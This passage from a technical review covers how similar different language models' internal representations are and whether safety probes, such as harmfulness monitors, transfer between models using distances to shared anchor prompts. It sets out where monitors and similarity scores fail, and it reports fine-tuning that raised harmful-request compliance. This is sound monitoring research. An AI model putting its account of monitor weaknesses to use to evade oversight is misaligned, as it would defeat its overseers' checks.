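| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. This is good evidence that the trend's disappearance in Gröger and colleagues' results depends partly on how they handled layers, though it does not establish that global convergence is real. Two of the families had only three model sizes each. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend,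 contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

The fixed-layer result also depends on preprocessing, whether similarity is measured by CKA or by nearest-neighbor overlap. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbors when Shi and colleagues capped extreme values and scaled activations to length 1. When they only scaled the activations, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

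The two groups disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration eliminates its trend, while Shi and colleagues found that calibration changes the trend by at most 0.06 in any model family. Shi and colleagues also proved that debiased CKA averages zero under shuffling, with a typical fluctuation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, so calibration should have little to subtract. They measured the trend within families, whereas Gröger and colleagues measured it across all models, but it is unclear whether this explains the disagreement.

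### Which relations models share

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected to the contrast between local and global similarity. Nearest-neighbor overlap measures only which inputs are related, while CKA also measures how strongly, so the two differ in more than scale. To get a global measure that ignores distances, the paper built each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all inputs, and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this overlap grew with model size much as nearest-neighbor overlap did.

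A stricter test also required the distances to match. Each shared link counted in full only if it had the same relative length in both models, and a tolerance set how quickly its weight fell with the mismatch. At a tolerance of 0.1, for instance, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. Average agreement then dropped to 39% of its original level for neighbors and 35% for trees, and the growth in agreement with model size faded as the tolerance got smaller. This suggests that the important distinction is between which inputs are related and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global structure.

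The evidence for shared global structure is weaker than it looks, though. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of the links the two models shared when Shi and colleagues measured the overlap.

All these experiments pair language models with models of images or video, so they bear only indirectly on two language models. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, distinguish similarity (shared neighborhoods) from alignment (shared coordinates). Only alignment lets a classifier work on new representations without refitting, so even perfect agreement on neighbors would not let a tester copy a probe from one model to another. They trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages with the same higher-level grammar and different words. Sentences and their translations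 had similar neighbors in the middle layers, even when a separate model processed each language. Within a single bilingual model, alignment also required enough training sentences that mixed the two languages.

### Comparing with untrained networks

Shuffling the texts gives the similarity score to expect when they don't correspond. Another control keeps the texts matched and replaces the trained networks with copies whose weights are still random. These copies have learned nothing, but they tend to produce similar activations for similar inputs, so two of them can score as similar because they received the same texts. In a synthetic test by Gröger and colleagues, calibration reduced the score of unrelated random networks to zero, but the inputs were random numbers. Real sentences share words and differ in length, and even random weights can carry those patterns into the activations.

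Kornblith and colleagues used this control on image classifiers, comparing untrained networks with each other and with trained ones. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports very high similarity (CKA of nearly 1) between the first layers of a trained vision network and an untrained one.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports that two language models scored far higher on CKA similarity before training than after.

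| Measure, middle layers | Both models untrained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbors | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |

The figures cover only one pair of models because memory limits prevented Cárdenas Piepereit from running the same control on the others. The pair is also rather unusual. Qwen2-0.5B generates text and lets each token draw only on earlier ones, while the part of FLAN-T5 that was measured reads the whole input in both directions. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the inversion to a few coordinates with very large values, which dominate CKA and Procrustes in trained models but affect the rank-based measure less.

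The number of inputs may explain even more. The similarity analysis used 24 pairs of concepts, presumably at most 48 inputs, while the models have widths of 896 and 768. If Cárdenas Piepereit used the plain formula for CKA, unrelated random activations of that size would score about 0.94, so the untrained models' 0.82 could be due entirely to chance. In the trained models, a few huge coordinates reduce the effective dimension, possibly to little more than 1. At that dimension, Shi and colleagues' formula gives a chance level of about 1/47, or 0.02, and the trained score of 0.013 to 0.015 is no higher. Both CKA scores may therefore be weak evidence about what the models share. The debiased estimator or a shuffled baseline would show whether either score exceeds chance.

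Cárdenas Piepereit also fitted networks that translate one model's activations into another's, and inserted the translated activations while the second model was writing. With Qwen2-0.5B as the source and Phi-3-mini as the target, the output indicated the correct source question in 23.3% of 30 trials, compared with 0% when the activation came from a different question. Neither of the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target showed any effect.

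*The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Six language models from five families had a median calibrated CKA of 0.907, and no pair scored below 0.834. Between trained and untrained models, the median was 0.041, but scores varied widely, with one pair as high as 0.544. This control is compatible with the one above because each pair contained only one untrained model. It shows that training changes the activations greatly, but it doesn't show how similar two untrained models would have been on the same sentences.

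### Why the figures for similar models differ so much

Radwan's score for Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B is 0.965. Cárdenas Piepereit compared an earlier, smaller Qwen model, an earlier version of Mistral-7B, and Phi-3-mini with one another. The middle-layer CKA of these three pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.42.

| | Radwan | Cárdenas Piepereit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 5,000 sentences from film reviews | Single concepts, probably 48 at most |
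| Tokens | Average over the sentence | Average without the first token |
| Layers | Middle | Middle |
| Estimator | Linear CKA on 200 principal components, calibrated by shuffling | CKA, not calibrated |
| Control | Trained against untrained | Both untrained, for one other pair |
| CKA between generative models | 0.834–0.978 | 0.16–0.42 |

The estimator does not explain this gap, because plain CKA is inflated when there are too few inputs, and here the smaller set of texts gave the lower scores. Calibration also barely changes Radwan's figures. With 5,000 sentences and 200 components, the chance level is at most 0.04, and correcting for it lowers a score of 0.91 by less than 0.01. The estimator does matter in other comparisons, such as those between small models of different families, where debiased CKA is only about 0.2.

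The treatment of the first token is a better candidate. In many language models, the first token has an enormous activation that is nearly the same whatever the text. When Cárdenas Piepereit included it in the average, almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1. Centering subtracts a constant, but it doesn't fully remove the first token's contribution, because an average over T tokens contains 1/T of that activation and so varies with sentence length. If Radwan's averages included the first token, part of the 0.907 could come from sentence length, which would affect the averages in all six models.

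Radwan's analysis fits this explanation but does not prove it. The global similarity that survived calibration in the language models consisted of a single dominant direction. CKA can be high because of such a direction alone. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) shows that almost all of a layer's principal components can be deleted, smallest first, before CKA shows as much change as it does between two training runs. Shuffling cannot expose the problem, because sentence length is a real property of the text. Radwan repeated the test on Wikipedia sentences, but this doesn't rule the problem out either, since those also vary in length. Dropping the first token, or comparing only sentences of equal length, would rule it out.

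Layer depth made little difference to Radwan's scores. On the Wikipedia sentences, the median was 0.907 a quarter of the way through the models and 0.886 at three quarters. Usama and Chang, who used the last token of each problem instead of an average, found that CKA fell steeply between earlier and later layers. The choice of layer may therefore matter more for some ways of summarizing a text than for others.

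Nearest-neighbor scores are also hard to compare across papers. Shi and colleagues kept the number of neighbors, k, at 10 and raised the number of captioned images from 256 to 16,384. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but relative to chance it rose from about 2 times to about 14 times. For copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, the overlap hardly changed. Shi and colleagues found that scores stay comparable if k grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

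Comparisons between scores within one study are more reliable than the absolute scores. Radwan and Cárdenas Piepereit both found, using CKA, that models that generate text from left to right resemble each other more than they resemble models that read in both directions. Radwan's median score was 0.907 among generative models and 0.390 between generative and BERT-type models. Cárdenas Piepereit's scores against FLAN-T5 were all 0.11 or lower. But nearest-neighbor overlap did not separate the two groups, so even this ordering depends on the measure.

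## Measuring similarity on one safety concept

A developer who wants to move a harmfulness probe from one model to another cares about a single concept, but CKA compares everything the two models represent about a set of texts. The score can therefore be low even when both models represent harmfulness identically, or high even when one of them doesn't represent it at all.

### Two cases in which CKA misleads

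This example reuses the four requests about killing a person or a Python process, where c = (1, 1, −1, −1) marks harmfulness and n = (1, −1, 1, −1) marks whether each request is a question or a command.

Suppose model A has a single coordinate, c, and model B has two, [c, 2n]. Both separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, and A's probe works on B if the second coordinate is given a weight of zero. A's table of dot products is ccᵀ and B's is ccᵀ + 4nnᵀ. Since c and n are at right angles and each has a squared length of 4, the products of the tables' matching entries add up to 16. The tables' Frobenius norms are 4 and √272 (about 16.5), so CKA is 16 / (4 × 16.5), or about 0.24.

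Now let A be [c, 2n] and B be [2n]. B has the same activation for "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?", so no probe on B can do better than guessing. Yet CKA is 256 / (16.5 × 16), or about 0.97, because the models share the larger coordinate, 2n.

| Model A | Model B | CKA | AUROC of the best harmfulness probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [c] | [c, 2n] | 0.24 | 1 |
| [c, 2n] | [2n] | 0.97 | 0.5 |

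A larger sample would not correct these scores, because 4,000 requests in the same proportions give the same two numbers. Comparing the 0.97 with a shuffled baseline would not show that it is due to chance, because the models do share n.

The second case follows a general rule. If B is a copy of A with one principal component removed, CKA equals √(1 − ε), where ε is that component's squared variance divided by the sum of all the components' squared variances. Here the removed component has variance 1 and the other has variance 4, so ε is 1/17. If a concept is a principal component with a tenth of the variance of the largest one, ε is below 0.01, and deleting the concept from one model leaves CKA above 0.995.

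### CKA as an average over all possible tasks

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give the general reason. They describe a task by a vector z with one target value for each of M texts. For harmfulness, z would be 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. In each model they look for weights w whose scores Xw match the targets, and they penalize large weights. That means maximizing

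(1/M) zᵀXw − (b/2) wᵀw

where b sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz / (Mb). If half the texts are harmful, this is the concept direction up to scale.

The scores that these weights assign to the texts, called the readout, are XXᵀz / (Mb). The second model's readout is the same with Y in place of X. Multiplying the two readouts text by text, adding up and leaving out the constants gives their agreement on this one task:

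zᵀ XXᵀ YYᵀ z

The next step is to average over many tasks. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each text's target is 1 or −1. The product of two different texts' targets then averages zero, while each target times itself is always 1. Only the diagonal of XXᵀYYᵀ survives the averaging, and its sum is

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩

This is the numerator of CKA. The denominator comes from the same average for each model paired with itself. CKA is therefore the agreement between the two models' best readouts, averaged over random labellings of the texts and then normalized. Harmfulness is one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such labellings of 1,000 texts.

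CKA also weights the tasks unequally. It weights each component by its variance in both models, so a concept with little variance hardly affects the average. Harvey and colleagues show that penalizing the variance of the readout, instead of the size of its weights, turns the same average into a form of CCA. That removes the weighting by variance, but harmfulness would still be only one direction among thousands.

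A more direct remedy is to skip the averaging and keep z fixed. In the first case above, the harmfulness readout is 4c from both models, so they agree perfectly. In the second, A's readout is 4c and B's is zero for every request, so they don't agree at all. Harvey and colleagues suggest this one-task version for testing specific hypotheses but leave the choice of tasks to later work. A tester who uses it should fit the weights on some texts and compare the readouts on others. In a wide model, weights fitted to a few hundred texts can reproduce almost any labels on those texts, so two unrelated models would seem to agree.

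Some indirect evidence suggests that using task labels matters in practice. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) used the stability of a model's representational geometry to predict how well one can steer the model along a direction. Across 35 to 69 embedding models, stability measures that used task labels correlated with steerability at 0.89 to 0.97, while measures without labels correlated at only about 0.10 on real-world tasks. This evidence is indirect because each measure describes a single model rather than comparing two.

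### Mixing harmful and harmless prompts

Most researchers restrict CKA more simply, by choosing prompts related to safety. In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions through four chat models from different families. They took the harmful requests from three safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from two collections of ordinary instructions, and matched the two groups for length in tokens. In each model, they used the last token's activation at the layer where the two groups were farthest apart. The first version of their paper reports the CKA scores.

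CKA ranged from 0.676 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to 0.881 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Shuffling one model's prompts never produced a score as high as the unshuffled score for any pair (p < 0.001). The researchers conclude that the geometry separating harmful from harmless prompts recurs across model families, but warn that the shuffle does not control for how each model splits text into tokens or for the lengths of the activations.

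Topic is a larger problem. Requests from a safety benchmark differ from ordinary instructions in subject, vocabulary and style, and any model that registers these differences will put the two groups in different places. That alone can produce a high score. Suppose the split between the groups accounts for a share p of the variance in each model, and the rest is spread evenly over 100 directions that have nothing to do with each other in the two models. With enough prompts,

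CKA = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/100)

If p is a fifth, CKA is 0.86, even though the models' representations share only the split between harmful and harmless prompts. Shuffling all the prompts destroys that split, so the score passes the test easily. Shuffling prompts only within each group would preserve the split, and the shuffled scores would also be about 0.86.

The choice of layer probably made the split between the two groups especially influential. Lee and colleagues searched up to ten principal components, and at the chosen layers the group means lay 2.4 to 3.4 standard deviations apart along one of them. At that distance, group membership explains about 60% to 74% of the variance along that component.

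*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) reports the same effect in vision models. When the images span many categories, similarity in how models represent the categories largely determines CKA and hides differences in how they represent individual images. The models with the least capacity scored highest, which the paper attributes to their limited ability to represent anything beyond the categories. Using only images of dog breeds removed this effect and revealed how the architectures differed.

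*SKIN-DEEP* also shows that two models can have a high CKA score and still depend on different directions for refusal. Lee and colleagues removed single directions from the activations of Llama and Qwen, the pair with the highest CKA, and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts. Removing the first principal component cut Llama's refusals from 14 to 2 but barely changed Qwen's, which went from 86 to 84. Removing the concept direction cut Qwen's refusals from 86 to 68 and left Llama's at 14. Llama's results rest on few prompts, though, because it refused only 14 before any direction was removed.

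### Comparing the change on harmful and harmless prompts

Computing CKA separately for each group is one way to keep the split out of the score. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* to study a side effect of fine-tuning. They trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, none of them harmful. After training, the smaller model complied with 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the larger model complied with 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

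To find the layers responsible, they compared each model with its fine-tuned version on 300 harmful prompts and, separately, on 300 harmless ones. Since 1 − CKA measures how much the arrangement of the prompts has changed, they divided one change by the other:

r_CKA = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that fine-tuning altered the arrangement of harmful prompts more than that of harmless ones.

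| Model and layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | r_CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |

Distances make it easier to see differences that are easy to miss in the CKA scores. At layer 23 of the smaller model, the two scores differ by only 0.1, but one distance is more than twice the other. This may explain why CKA hardly varied from concept to concept in *GRAFT* (2026), which compared four instruction-tuned models with versions trained further on human preferences. The standard deviation across concepts was only 8% of the mean. If the mean was about 0.9, the standard deviation was about 0.07, which is small relative to 0.9 but large relative to an average distance of 0.1.

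However, the ratio becomes unstable when both changes are small. Layer 6 of the smaller model has almost the same ratio as layer 23, but layer 6's changes are only about 0.02 and 0.01, and Zhu and colleagues dismiss the early layers as noise. They also used the plain formula with 300 prompts and activations of 2,048 or 3,584 numbers, which can make both scores too high, possibly by different amounts.

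The two groups of prompts may also differ in more than harmfulness. The harmful prompts cover ten categories, such as malware and fraud, while the harmless ones are a random sample of general instructions. If the harmless prompts are more varied, broad differences in topic could keep their CKA high after fine-tuning, and the ratio would exceed 1 for reasons unrelated to safety. This cannot explain all the results, because the ratio falls below 1 in the later layers of the larger model. Computing the same ratio for harmless prompts from ten narrow subjects would help test this explanation.

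To test whether the ratio identifies layers that matter, Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along a direction that separates refusing from complying. In the larger model, penalizing layers 15 to 19, where the ratio was highest, lowered compliance with harmful requests from 25.3% to 11.3%. Extending the penalty to layer 23, which added mostly layers with ratios below 1, raised compliance to 19.3%. In the smaller model, penalizing the layers with the highest ratios lowered compliance only to 18.7%. Also penalizing layer 19 and layers 27 to 32 brought compliance back to 10.0%, although the ratio in layers 27 to 32 was only 1.09 to 1.22. The results support a boundary near 1, but a higher ratio did not reliably mark the layers that mattered most.

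Separating the groups creates a more basic problem for a harmfulness monitor. All harmful prompts share the property of being harmful, and centering removes whatever they share. If we keep only the two harmful requests in the example, c is (1, 1) before centering and (0, 0) after. The ratio therefore reflects how the models arrange harmful requests relative to one another, not whether they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that new probes told harmful from harmless prompts with about 98% accuracy both before and after fine-tuning, even though r_CKA had reached 2.27. The task was easy, though, because the probes could also have relied on topic.

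A tester can also compute the two CKA scores for models from different families, but the ratio is then harder to interpret because neither model was derived from the other.

### Comparing words within and across contexts

A score for harmfulness also needs a point of comparison in other concepts. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, provide one for ordinary words. They used 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, none of which had received instruction tuning. They compared two kinds of relation:

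- Within a concept, they took 40 words, such as "belief", "road" and "carpet", and found 100 passages from Wikipedia for each. The table of dot products then shows how the activation for one word varies with its context.
- Between concepts, they put about 300 words into the same sentence, such as "Thinking of the following concept: road." The table then shows how different words relate to each other in one context.

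They used the debiased estimator and calibrated the scores with 200 shuffles. For most pairs of models, CKA between layers at the same relative depth stayed above 0.7 for both relations, with a modest drop near the end.

They then checked whether simpler properties of the words could explain the similarity between concepts. In one control they randomly reassigned the words among six sentence templates, which kept the words and their positions but destroyed the link between word and context. In another they compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Similarity scores between language models were higher in the real contexts than in either control, and the gap widened in later layers. A randomly chosen score from the real contexts is higher than a randomly chosen score from a control more than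 91% of the time. This is more informative than the reported p-value (below 0.0001), because many scores involve the same models and so are not independent.

The scrambled contexts are the more convincing control. The low scores against Word2Vec and GloVe show that those vectors do not account for the similarity, but two language models could still share statistics of word use that the older methods do not capture.

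None of the 40 words in the first test is a safety concept, so its main lesson for a safety monitor is how widespread the similarity is. If "carpet" and "belief" routinely score above 0.7, a score of 0.7 for "poison" would show nothing special about poison. Even a higher score would need careful interpretation, because passages containing "poison" might range from crime novels to gardening advice, and two models could arrange them similarly based on topic alone. Models with safety training could also differ from the ones tested here.

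### Comparison sets that isolate the concept

The set has to include prompts of both kinds, or centering removes the concept, but the two kinds should differ in as little else as possible. Matched pairs like those Wu and Wei wrote for training probes come closest to this, because the two prompts in each pair have nearly the same topic, length and style.

Hu and colleagues subtract a word's activation in a neutral sentence from its activation in another context. Doing something similar with each pair, by subtracting the harmless activation from the harmful one, would discard the concept direction, because that direction is the average of the differences and centering removes it. CKA would then measure only how similarly the pairs deviate from the average in the two models. Leaving out the centering does not help, because any two models would score 1 if the difference were the same for every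 pair within each model, whatever those differences represent.

The one-task score avoids this difficulty. The tester fits a harmfulness readout in each model on some of the pairs, computes the correlation between the two readouts on the remaining pairs, and compares it with the correlations obtained when the same prompts are labelled in other ways. The first baseline uses random labels. Harvey and colleagues showed that agreement averaged over coin-flip labels is CKA itself, so this comparison tests whether the models agree more on harmfulness than their general similarity would predict. A stricter baseline flips a coin within each pair to decide which prompt to call harmful, which keeps topics balanced between the two labels and removes only the link between label and harmfulness.

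Any trait with a large variance in both models will show higher agreement than random labels, so the tester should also repeat the procedure for other concepts that probes detect about equally well and that account for a similar share of the variance, such as politeness or whether a request concerns the past. An agreement of 0.8 on harmfulness means little if these concepts average 0.82, but much more if they average 0.5. With 19 comparison concepts, harmfulness would have the highest agreement by chance one time in 20 if it were no different from the rest.

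| Comparison | What it rules out | What can still produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling all prompts | Chance similarity from few texts or wide models | Topic, style, length |
| Shuffling only within the harmful and harmless groups | The split between the groups, including harmfulness itself | Finer topics within each group |
| Matched harmless prompts | Most differences in topic and style | The words that differ within a pair |
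| Random splits of the same prompts | The models' general similarity on these prompts | Any strong trait that follows the harm labels |
| Other concepts of similar strength | Similarity that any strong concept would show | Cues found only in harmful prompts |

None of the three studies combines these comparisons for a safety concept. *SKIN-DEEP* uses safety prompts but no matched pairs, Zhu and colleagues use a harmless group that may differ in variety from the harmful one, and Hu and colleagues test many concepts but none about safety. Even the full design would not test whether one model's readout works on another, because it fits a separate readout to each model's own activations. The two readouts could classify every request the same way even if the first model's readout weights were useless on the second model.

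## Carrying a probe across by distances to shared examples

A probe trained on one model can run on another if both models describe a request with the same list of numbers. The request's distances to a fixed set of examples provide such a list. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained a small image network several times from different random weights. The images had different coordinates each time but lay at nearly the same distances from one another.

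### Coordinates made of distances

The method starts with a set of examples, the anchors a₁ to a_k, which go through every model. If e(x) is a model's activation for input x, the relative representation of x is its cosine similarity to each anchor:

r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k))]

This list has k entries, whatever the model's width. Moschella and colleagues assume that one model's activations differ from another's only by a transformation that preserves angles, such as a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale. If so, both models produce the same list for the same input.

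Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, with anchors A, B and C at 0°, 90° and 180° and an input at 30°. The table gives the angle between the input and each anchor in this model and in two altered copies.

| | Original | Rotated by 40° | First axis stretched twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the input | 30° | 70° | 16° |
| Distance to A | 30° | 30° | 16° |
| Distance to B | 60° | 60° | 74° |
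| Distance to C | 150° | 150° | 164° |

Rotation moves the input and the anchors together, so the distances between them don't change. Stretching moves the input from (0.87, 0.5) to (1.73, 0.5), which is at an angle of about 16°, but the anchors keep their directions because they lie on the axes.

A probe might raise an alarm when an input is within 40° of A. An input at 49° raises no alarm in the original model, but stretching moves it to 30°, where it raises one. In two dimensions, stretching keeps the inputs in the same order by distance to A, so the AUROC would stay the same and only the threshold would be wrong. In three or more dimensions, stretching can also change the order.

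Adding the same vector to every activation also changes the angles. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalization inside many networks to keep activations centered.

They tested the idea on text by training a classifier to sort questions by the kind of answer expected, using the output of one encoder (a model that turns text into activations), and then applying it to another encoder. The score (weighted F1, where 100 is perfect) was 21 with raw activations and 76 with relative representations, compared with 88 for classifiers used with the encoder they were trained on. A classifier trained on English product reviews scored 83 on a Spanish encoder when the anchors were translated reviews, and 79 when they were sentences from Wikipedia. Encoders of the same text can therefore be similar enough for the method to work, though with a clear loss.

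### Applying the method to monitors

Bakker and Louizos asked whether the same coordinates could carry a monitor from one language model to another. They use the angle instead of its cosine:

s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (||u|| ||v||))

Let h_ℓ(x) be the activation for x after layer ℓ. The single-layer version is

r_ℓ(x) = [s(h_ℓ(x), h_ℓ(a₁)), …, s(h_ℓ(x), h_ℓ(a_k))]

It still requires the tester to decide which layers of the two models correspond. The all-layer version avoids that choice by joining the activations of all L layers into one long vector before measuring any angles:

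g(x) = [h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_{L−1}(x)]

R(x) = [s(g(x), g(a₁)), …, s(g(x), g(a_k))]

For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) contains 131,072 numbers, but R(x) contains only one per anchor. Bakker and Louizos join the layers without rescaling them, so layers with large activations count for more. If two inputs each have activations of length 1 in one layer and length 10 in another, and their cosines in those layers are 0.9 and 0.1, the cosine of the joined vectors is (0.9 + 100 × 0.1)/101, or about 0.11, which is close to the second layer's cosine.

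The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the anchors from the training examples and fix their order.
2. Run them through the source model and store their activations at the last token of the prompt.
3. Compute the distances from each labelled training example to the anchors, and fit a logistic regression to those distances.
4. Freeze the probe, along with the means and standard deviations that standardize its inputs.
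5. Run the same anchors through the target model. For each new request, compute the distances to the target's anchor activations and feed them to the frozen probe.

### Models, tasks and labels

The study covers three kinds of task. For trivia, Bakker and Louizos used 783 to 1,000 questions from each of TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU, with two or four possible answers per question. At the last token before the model answered, one probe predicted which option the model would choose and another predicted which was correct. These probes used 300 anchors.

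The safety experiment used 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a curated collection, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. Each model wrote its own answers, and Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model trained to judge safety, labelled them safe or unsafe. All 600 training prompts served as anchors, and the probe received the distances to these anchors, averaged over all tokens of the answer.

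Both tasks used the same six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model was the target in turn, with the other five as sources.

The mathematics task was to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether the final answer would be correct. Several of the six models solved too few problems for this, so Bakker and Louizos used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They used 2,000 training problems and 300 anchors.

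Unsafe answers were rare. On BeaverTails, they made up 2.0% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B and 12.2% of those from Mistral-7B. A test set of 200 prompts would contain about four unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-3B and 24 from Mistral-7B, so the BeaverTails results are noisy.

### How much performance carried over

The table shows AUROC for the all-layer version. In the trivia rows, the task is to predict the correct option. The last column compares the chosen source probe with the target's own distance-based probe.

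| Task | Same model, raw activations | Same model, distances | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 59% |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.769 | 79% |
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 100% |
| MMLU, four options | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.943 | 99% |
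| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 100% |
| SciQ, four options | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 99% |
| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Safety, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

Replacing activations with distances within one model lowered performance by at most 0.016, and improved it in mathematics. Most of the loss came from changing models. Averaged by task, transferred probes retained 91% of their above-chance performance for the correct trivia answer, 85% for safety and 88% for mathematics. The 91% average includes a much weaker result on TruthfulQA. Probes for the option the model would choose retained 99%.

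To choose a source without labels from the target, Bakker and Louizos tested each candidate probe on the other source models and picked the one with the highest average AUROC. This requires labelled data from at least two source models. It helped most on BeaverTails, where Mistral-7B was a poor source, but the resulting AUROC of 0.864 has a standard error of 0.046. Using five labelled source models instead of two made no difference on that dataset.

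Bakker and Louizos used the source models to select the best single layer, but this did not help consistently. The transferred probes again reached 0.864 on BeaverTails but only 0.820 on Toxic-chat. The all-layer probes also lost less performance than ordinary probes when the monitored model was lightly fine-tuned.

Nonlinear probes transferred less reliably than linear ones. A small neural network trained on the source's distances had an average AUROC of only 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat when applied to other models. Standardizing its inputs with the mean and standard deviation of the target's own anchors, which requires no labels, raised these figures to 0.765 and 0.780. The improvement suggests that the distances differ in scale between models. In a check on linear probes, the same correction changed AUROC by about 0.01 at most.

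### Copied probes and scrambled anchors

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so distance-based probes can be compared directly with probes whose weights are copied from one model to the other. On trivia, copied probes averaged 0.48 and distance-based probes 0.94. Individual copied probes scored from 0.20 to 0.70, as expected if the copied weights pointed in an arbitrary direction in the new model. On safety, copied probes averaged 0.50 and distance-based probes 0.74. The distance-based method did not work in every case. For example, the BeaverTails probe from Mistral scored 0.43 on Llama.

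*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain from a related idea. The researchers trained detectors for false answers on one model and tested them on another. Detectors that used hidden states scored 0.47 to 0.52, while detectors whose features took account of distances between tokens in the same text scored 0.62 to 0.67. However, perplexity scored about 0.63 without any transfer, and it depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words.

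Bakker and Louizos also shuffled the target model's distances so that each one was paired with a weight learned for a different anchor. With every anchor mismatched, average AUROC on BeaverTails was only 0.524, compared with 0.812 for the correct pairing. On Toxic-chat it was 0.582, compared with 0.816. This confirms that the probes depend on the pairing of anchors, but so would almost any probe that gives its inputs different weights.

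A more informative test hid which anchors corresponded across the models. A matching program had to recover the pairing using only the distances among the 600 anchors in each model, without the prompts or any labels. It matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching.

| How anchors were paired | Anchors matched correctly | AUROC of the transferred safety probe |
|---|---|---|
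| Known prompts | 100% | 0.832 |
| Recovered from distances | 20.7% | 0.790 |
| At random | 0.16% | 0.548 |

A probe can evidently still work when many of the matches are wrong, presumably because the program often mismatches anchors that lie close together. On Toxic-chat, the program correctly matched 46.8% of anchors within a model family but only 5.3% between families. Between families, AUROC was 0.688 with the program's matches, compared with 0.846 with the known pairing.

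The matching used no safety labels, so its success is evidence that the models resemble each other in general rather than that they share a representation of harm. But general resemblance did not reliably predict which safety probes would transfer. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and training run, the rank correlation between how closely the anchor distances agreed and the transferred probe's AUROC was only 0.15. CKA was not a reliable predictor either.

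### New model families and fewer false alarms

Bakker and Louizos next applied the six-model probes to three models outside the original pool. Predictions of the correct trivia answer transferred well, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94, but safety results varied much more.

| Target | Prompts | Unsafe answers | Target's own probe | Transferred probe | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 1.0% | 0.951 | 0.792 | 65% |
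| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 9.0% | 0.896 | 0.876 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 4.8% | 0.856 | 0.630 | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 11.8% | 0.869 | 0.726 | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 1.5% | 0.852 | 0.575 | 21% |
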